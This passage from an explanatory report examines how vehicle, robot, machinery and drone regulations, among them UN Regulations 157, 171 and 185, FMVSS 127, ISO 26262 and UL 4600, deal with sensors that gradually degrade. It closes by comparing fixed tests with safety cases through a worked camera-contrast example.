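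Paragraph 5.1.6 requires self-checks that confirm the system's performance "at all times". Its example is a check that, after each start, the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range. This tests detection directly, so nobody has to measure the film on the sensor. However, the check is easy to pass. A white lorry may be detected at 150 metres through a film that hides a motorcyclist in dark clothes, and a camera that has turned by one degree still detects distant objects but puts them in the wrong place.

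Paragraph 7.1.6 requires the manufacturer to provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' range below the required minimums "over the lifetime of the system". A technical service, a test body working for the approval authority, measures the range on a vehicle submitted for approval, but the sensing requirements do not oblige anyone to measure it on older cars.

Some duties continue after the sale. Under paragraph 5.1.9, the manufacturer must run a process that keeps the system compliant over its lifetime, and a system that no longer meets the requirements must not switch on. The car also carries a data recorder, which logs severe failures and requests for the driver to take over (paragraph 8.2.1). The recorder is not required to log detection range, so it need not show a drop from 200 to 151 metres.

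### Blockage and misalignment in driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Paragraph 5.4.1 requires an active system to be able to detect failures that affect safe operation, and gives "sensor blockage, misalignment" as examples. Naming misalignment is useful, but the paragraph doesn't specify what angle of misalignment or how much lens blockage the system must detect, or how quickly. A manufacturer whose car detects a sensor misaligned by 5 degrees but not by 1 degree could argue that the smaller error does not affect safe operation, and the approval authority would have to judge that argument.

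Detection range, as defined in paragraph 2.20, must take account of how the sensor's components deteriorate over the vehicle's lifetime, so a manufacturer can't just quote the range of a new sensor. Unlike Regulation 157, this regulation has no table of minimum ranges to compare the figure with.

When the system detects that it is approaching one of its limits, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time" (paragraph 5.3.5.5). An alert one second before a crash would be hard to defend as appropriate, but the authority decides whether four seconds would be enough.

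Manufacturers must report to the authority at least once a year, including how often their systems switched off because of detected failures (paragraph 7.2.3). As with the cars' own logs, a low number may only mean that the monitors miss most of the bad sensors. The authority also checks production, normally every two years, but those checks cover newly built vehicles. Annex 3, paragraph 3.1, is more useful for older cars because UNECE requires the manufacturer's documents to describe how an inspector can check the system's current status.

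### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is numbered UN Regulation 185 in the final amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is also open to countries without type approval, such as the United States.

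Regulation 185 does not appear to be in force as of early December 2026. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, which represents Europe's car-parts suppliers, expected it to take effect around the turn of the year. A regulation takes effect in every country that is party to the agreement and has neither objected nor opted out, according to the United Nations notification (2026).

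Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, quotes a broad requirement that the system "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. A car that misses a pedestrian because of a dirty lens would fail this requirement, whatever made the lens dirty. But the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements, so it doesn't set a limit on how dirty a lens can be. Amendments from June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), require the manufacturer to describe how the system responds to failures, for example by switching to redundant parts or removing functions (paragraph 5.3.1.16).

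This vagueness is deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria than on three things listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026): the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks), its safety case, and monitoring in service. More detail may follow, since GlobalAutoRegs also lists at least two more planned rounds of amendments.

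GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if an authority has already approved them under the new regulation. Manufacturers using this exemption would no longer have to meet the minimum ranges of 46 to 150 metres, unless the authority expected them in the safety case.

The European Union already had rules for driverless vehicles in set areas, on set routes and in car parks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, combines performance requirements and tests with manufacturers' documents. According to Recital 5, this is because the systems are complex, and the documents should show that the system is free of unreasonable risk during its lifetime. Approval authorities or their technical services make the assessment (Article 3(2)).

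China has moved further towards common tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the industry ministry, before the standard was approved, said it covered the core of the UN text and added more detailed technical requirements and a uniform set of test scenarios.

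The United States has no federal standard that limits sensor degradation in automated driving. It helped draft the global text and planned to publish it for comment, but the text binds manufacturers there only if NHTSA turns it into a US rule. However, NHTSA's standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, does cover obstructed sensors. As issued in 2024, with a compliance date of September 2029, it requires the system to continuously detect malfunctions, including performance losses caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to show the driver a warning light. A time limit for the warning would be useful, since Vehicle 1 in the track tests took 15 minutes to report its covered radar.

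| Rule | Detecting degraded sensors | Limit | Who tests | Duty in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Self-checks at all times | Range of 46 to 150 m | Technical service, on a vehicle submitted for approval | Process for lifetime compliance |
| UN Regulation 171 | Blockage and misalignment named | None | Approval authority | Yearly report |
| UN driverless rules | Manufacturer describes response to failures | No number in the draft | Assessors of the safety case, with confirming track tests | Monitoring and reporting |
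| US FMVSS 127 | Malfunctions and obstructions | Braking tests, but no limit for dirt | Manufacturer, with spot checks by NHTSA | Recall if a safety defect emerges |

### A lens that dims over a year

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken circuit or a software error. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian against low sun. The EU regulation makes the same distinction. In Article 2, the European Commission defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause a failure" and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour. The Commission treats missed detections, fog and sunlight separately, as hazards without system faults.

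A camera's plastic cover might yellow and block another 3 per cent of the original light each month, for a loss of 36 per cent after a year. During the day, the camera would compensate with a longer exposure. At night, its images would become noisier, and the car would detect a pedestrian in dark clothes later than it used to.

Engineers applying ISO 26262 would have to decide when the cover became abnormal, even though it yellows gradually and each month's image is nearly as good as the last. If their list of camera faults contains only blocked, frozen and dead cameras, it omits the yellowed cover. Colleagues applying ISO 21448 would look for situations in which a working camera performs too poorly, but if they test at night with a new cover, the car detects the pedestrian and passes. Both teams can do their work properly without anyone examining how the car will perform after a year.

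A careful manufacturer can avoid this outcome by covering ageing under either standard. A written limit shared by both teams closes the gap. If the limit is a 20 per cent loss of light, the performance team runs its night tests with a cover that lets through 20 per cent less light, and the fault team builds a monitor that reacts to any greater loss. If the monitor reacts only at 30 per cent, neither team has covered losses between 20 and 30 per cent, and one of them has to extend its work.

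The classification has legal consequences under Regulation 171. The system "shall" be capable of detecting failures, but it only "shall aim to" detect when it has reached the limits of its design (paragraph 5.3.5.1). Under Annex 3, missing a "shall" requirement is non-compliance, but a manufacturer that misses a "shall aim to" requirement can still gain approval by showing why this happened and why the system remains free of unreasonable risk. This gives manufacturers some reason to classify a yellowing cover as a limitation. Regulation 157 mostly avoids the problem because its minimum ranges apply to the sensing system whether a fault or age reduces its range.

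ISO 26262 also covers latent faults, which are similar to hidden failures and become dangerous when combined with a second fault. For hardware in the strictest of the standard's four classes, at most a tenth of the faults that are harmless on their own may stay latent, weighted by how often they occur. This target is demanding for electronics but less useful for a plastic cover, which may be left out of the calculation, as it may be for diagnostic coverage.

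UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, is based on the safety case instead. The case has to cover wear and poor maintenance, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument and evidence hold up. The manufacturer therefore has to address the yellow cover whichever category it belongs to. UL 4600 also requires the safety performance indicators that Koopman recommends. For example, if the safety case assumes that covers lose less than 20 per cent of their light in five years, measurements of covers removed during repairs would test that assumption. But the standard doesn't prescribe the 20 per cent, and a manufacturer that overlooks yellowing depends on the assessor to raise it.

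### Industrial robots and other machinery

ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, sets its strictest requirements for safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone enters the cell. Each function must reach a performance level that limits how often it may fail dangerously. Level d, which is common for robots, allows one dangerous failure per million hours. A safety scanner that meets IEC 61496 has its own limits for detecting such faults.

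A camera that only guides the gripper is usually not part of a safety function. If it turns by one degree, the robot may miss or crush parts all day while every safety function still works. Leaving the camera out of the safety functions is reasonable as long as a fence or scanner keeps people away from the arm. If the same camera also has to recognise a person's hand, the robot's builder must treat it as safety equipment.

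The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, a hardware or software fault in a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely. That person will often see only what the machine's sensors report. None of these requirements sets a numerical limit for sensor wear. Any such limits are more likely to appear in the detailed European standards that manufacturers can follow to show compliance.

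Once a machine is in service, much of the responsibility passes to the employer who uses it. The manufacturer supplies instructions for inspection and maintenance, and national workplace law determines how far the employer must follow them.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The US rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, Part 108, is still a proposal. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal deadline of 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, operators depend on individual waivers and exemptions. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), describes the proposal as performance-based, meaning it specifies results more than equipment.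 Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted, so detailed sensor requirements would largely come from those standards.

Under the proposal, drones in some areas would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, while crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones. A drone could then rely heavily on receiving those broadcasts, which would make the condition of its radio receiver more important. If a corroded antenna connector weakens the signals by 6 decibels, the receiver picks up aircraft from only about half as far away. The drone keeps flying normally, because it receives nothing from an aircraft beyond that range, just as it would if no aircraft were there. Ryan notes that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance, though not this one.

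European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights outside the standard low-risk rules. The operator first rates the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the danger to other aircraft. Together these ratings give a level from I to VI, which determines how thoroughly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives. The third objective covers maintenance, and from level IV the fifth calls for a strategy to detect malfunctions that would create a hazard, alert the crew and manage the problem.

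It makes sense to tie the strictness to the risk, because a small drone over empty fields can do little harm when its barometer drifts. But the required strategy covers malfunctions and failures, and as with the yellow cover, it is unclear whether a slow drift counts as either. The method also sets no drift limit, so the operator has to propose one or rely on the manufacturer's.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

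Supporters of fixed tests want every manufacturer to face the same conditions and the same pass mark. Their best argument is that outsiders can check the result. An independent laboratory can buy the car, repeat the test and publish a failure. With a safety case, the manufacturer selects the hazards, the evidence and often the limit, and much of the material stays confidential. Under Regulation 171, for instance, the manufacturer keeps the detailed safety analysis and opens it only for inspection by the authority (Annex 3, paragraph 3.1.1). A well-written safety case may also persuade an approval office with few staff even if the engineering is weak.

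The best argument for safety cases is that no list of tests can cover everything that can happen to a car in ten years of use. A test with one kind of mud on one camera shows little about pitted glass, a sagging bracket or both together, and manufacturers can tune their software to a test they know in advance. CLEPA welcomes the UN framework's technology-neutral approach because it lets suppliers support different designs. A fixed limit for camera contrast would not apply to a lidar, and could be too strict for a car with a spare camera or too lax for one without. With a safety case, the manufacturer must explain why its own design is safe and keep checking that it is safe once it is in service.

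Neither side has much evidence on worn sensors. The new UN rules are too recent to have a track record, and the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. Most rules already mix the two approaches. Regulation 157, for example, includes both ranges and a lifetime process. In practice, the two sides disagree over which parts a regulator should prescribe.

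### Twenty per cent of contrast in one minute

A simple requirement shows where each approach runs into trouble: "detect 20% loss of camera contrast within one minute". As a fixed test, it first needs a definition of contrast. A common one compares the brightness of a light patch, *L*, and a dark patch, *D*:

*C* = (*L* − *D*)/(*L* + *D*)

With a light patch of 90 units and a dark one of 10, the contrast is 80/100, or 0.8. A hazy film that scatters 12.5 units of stray light onto both patches reduces it to 80/125, or 0.64, a 20 per cent loss. But the yellowing cover darkens both patches in the same proportion, so after a 36 per cent loss of light they measure 57.6 and 6.4, and the contrast is still 0.8. A car with a perfect monitor for haze could therefore pass this test without being able to detect a turned camera or a cover that lets through too little light at night.

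The second difficulty is the one-minute limit. A laboratory would probably cover the lens with a hazy sheet, imitating a splash of mud, and time the monitor's response. A monitor with a moving baseline would pass this test, although it can miss the same loss when it builds up slowly. The laboratory could check for this by adding the haze in 20 weekly steps of one percentage point. With the baseline from the earlier example, which moves a thirtieth of the way towards the current reading each day, the gap between the two would settle at around 4 points and never reach 20. This test would take almost five months, although replaying recorded images to the software could shorten it.

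For slow wear, a one-minute limit is also needlessly strict. If haze reduces contrast by 3 percentage points a month, waiting a week for more evidence allows less than one extra point of loss. But deciding every minute creates many chances for false alarms. A car driven for 300 hours a year makes 18,000 decisions, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would give its owner about two false warnings a year. A regulator would do better to set a short limit for sudden soiling and a much longer one for gradual loss.

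A safety case handles the 20 per cent threshold better than a fixed limit does, because different cars can need different thresholds. Suppose tests show that one car starts missing pedestrians when its camera has lost 35 per cent of its contrast. If the camera loses 3 points a month, an alarm at 20 per cent leaves five months to clean or repair it. Another car may already miss pedestrians at 15 per cent, so a fixed limit of 20 would allow an alarm that comes too late. The manufacturer is best placed to find these figures, but it also has an interest in reporting a convenient one, and without a common test an outsider can't easily show that the real figure is worse.

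Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer declares the car's detection range, subject to a legal minimum, and the technical service checks that the car achieves it. A rule for degraded cameras could work the same way. The manufacturer would declare how much haze, dimming and rotation the car tolerates and how soon it reacts, and justify those values in its safety case. A laboratory would then test the car at the declared values, using standard sheets for haze and dimming and a camera mount turned by a known angle for rotation. If the values were public, an inspector could repeat a short version of the test on an eight-year-old car.
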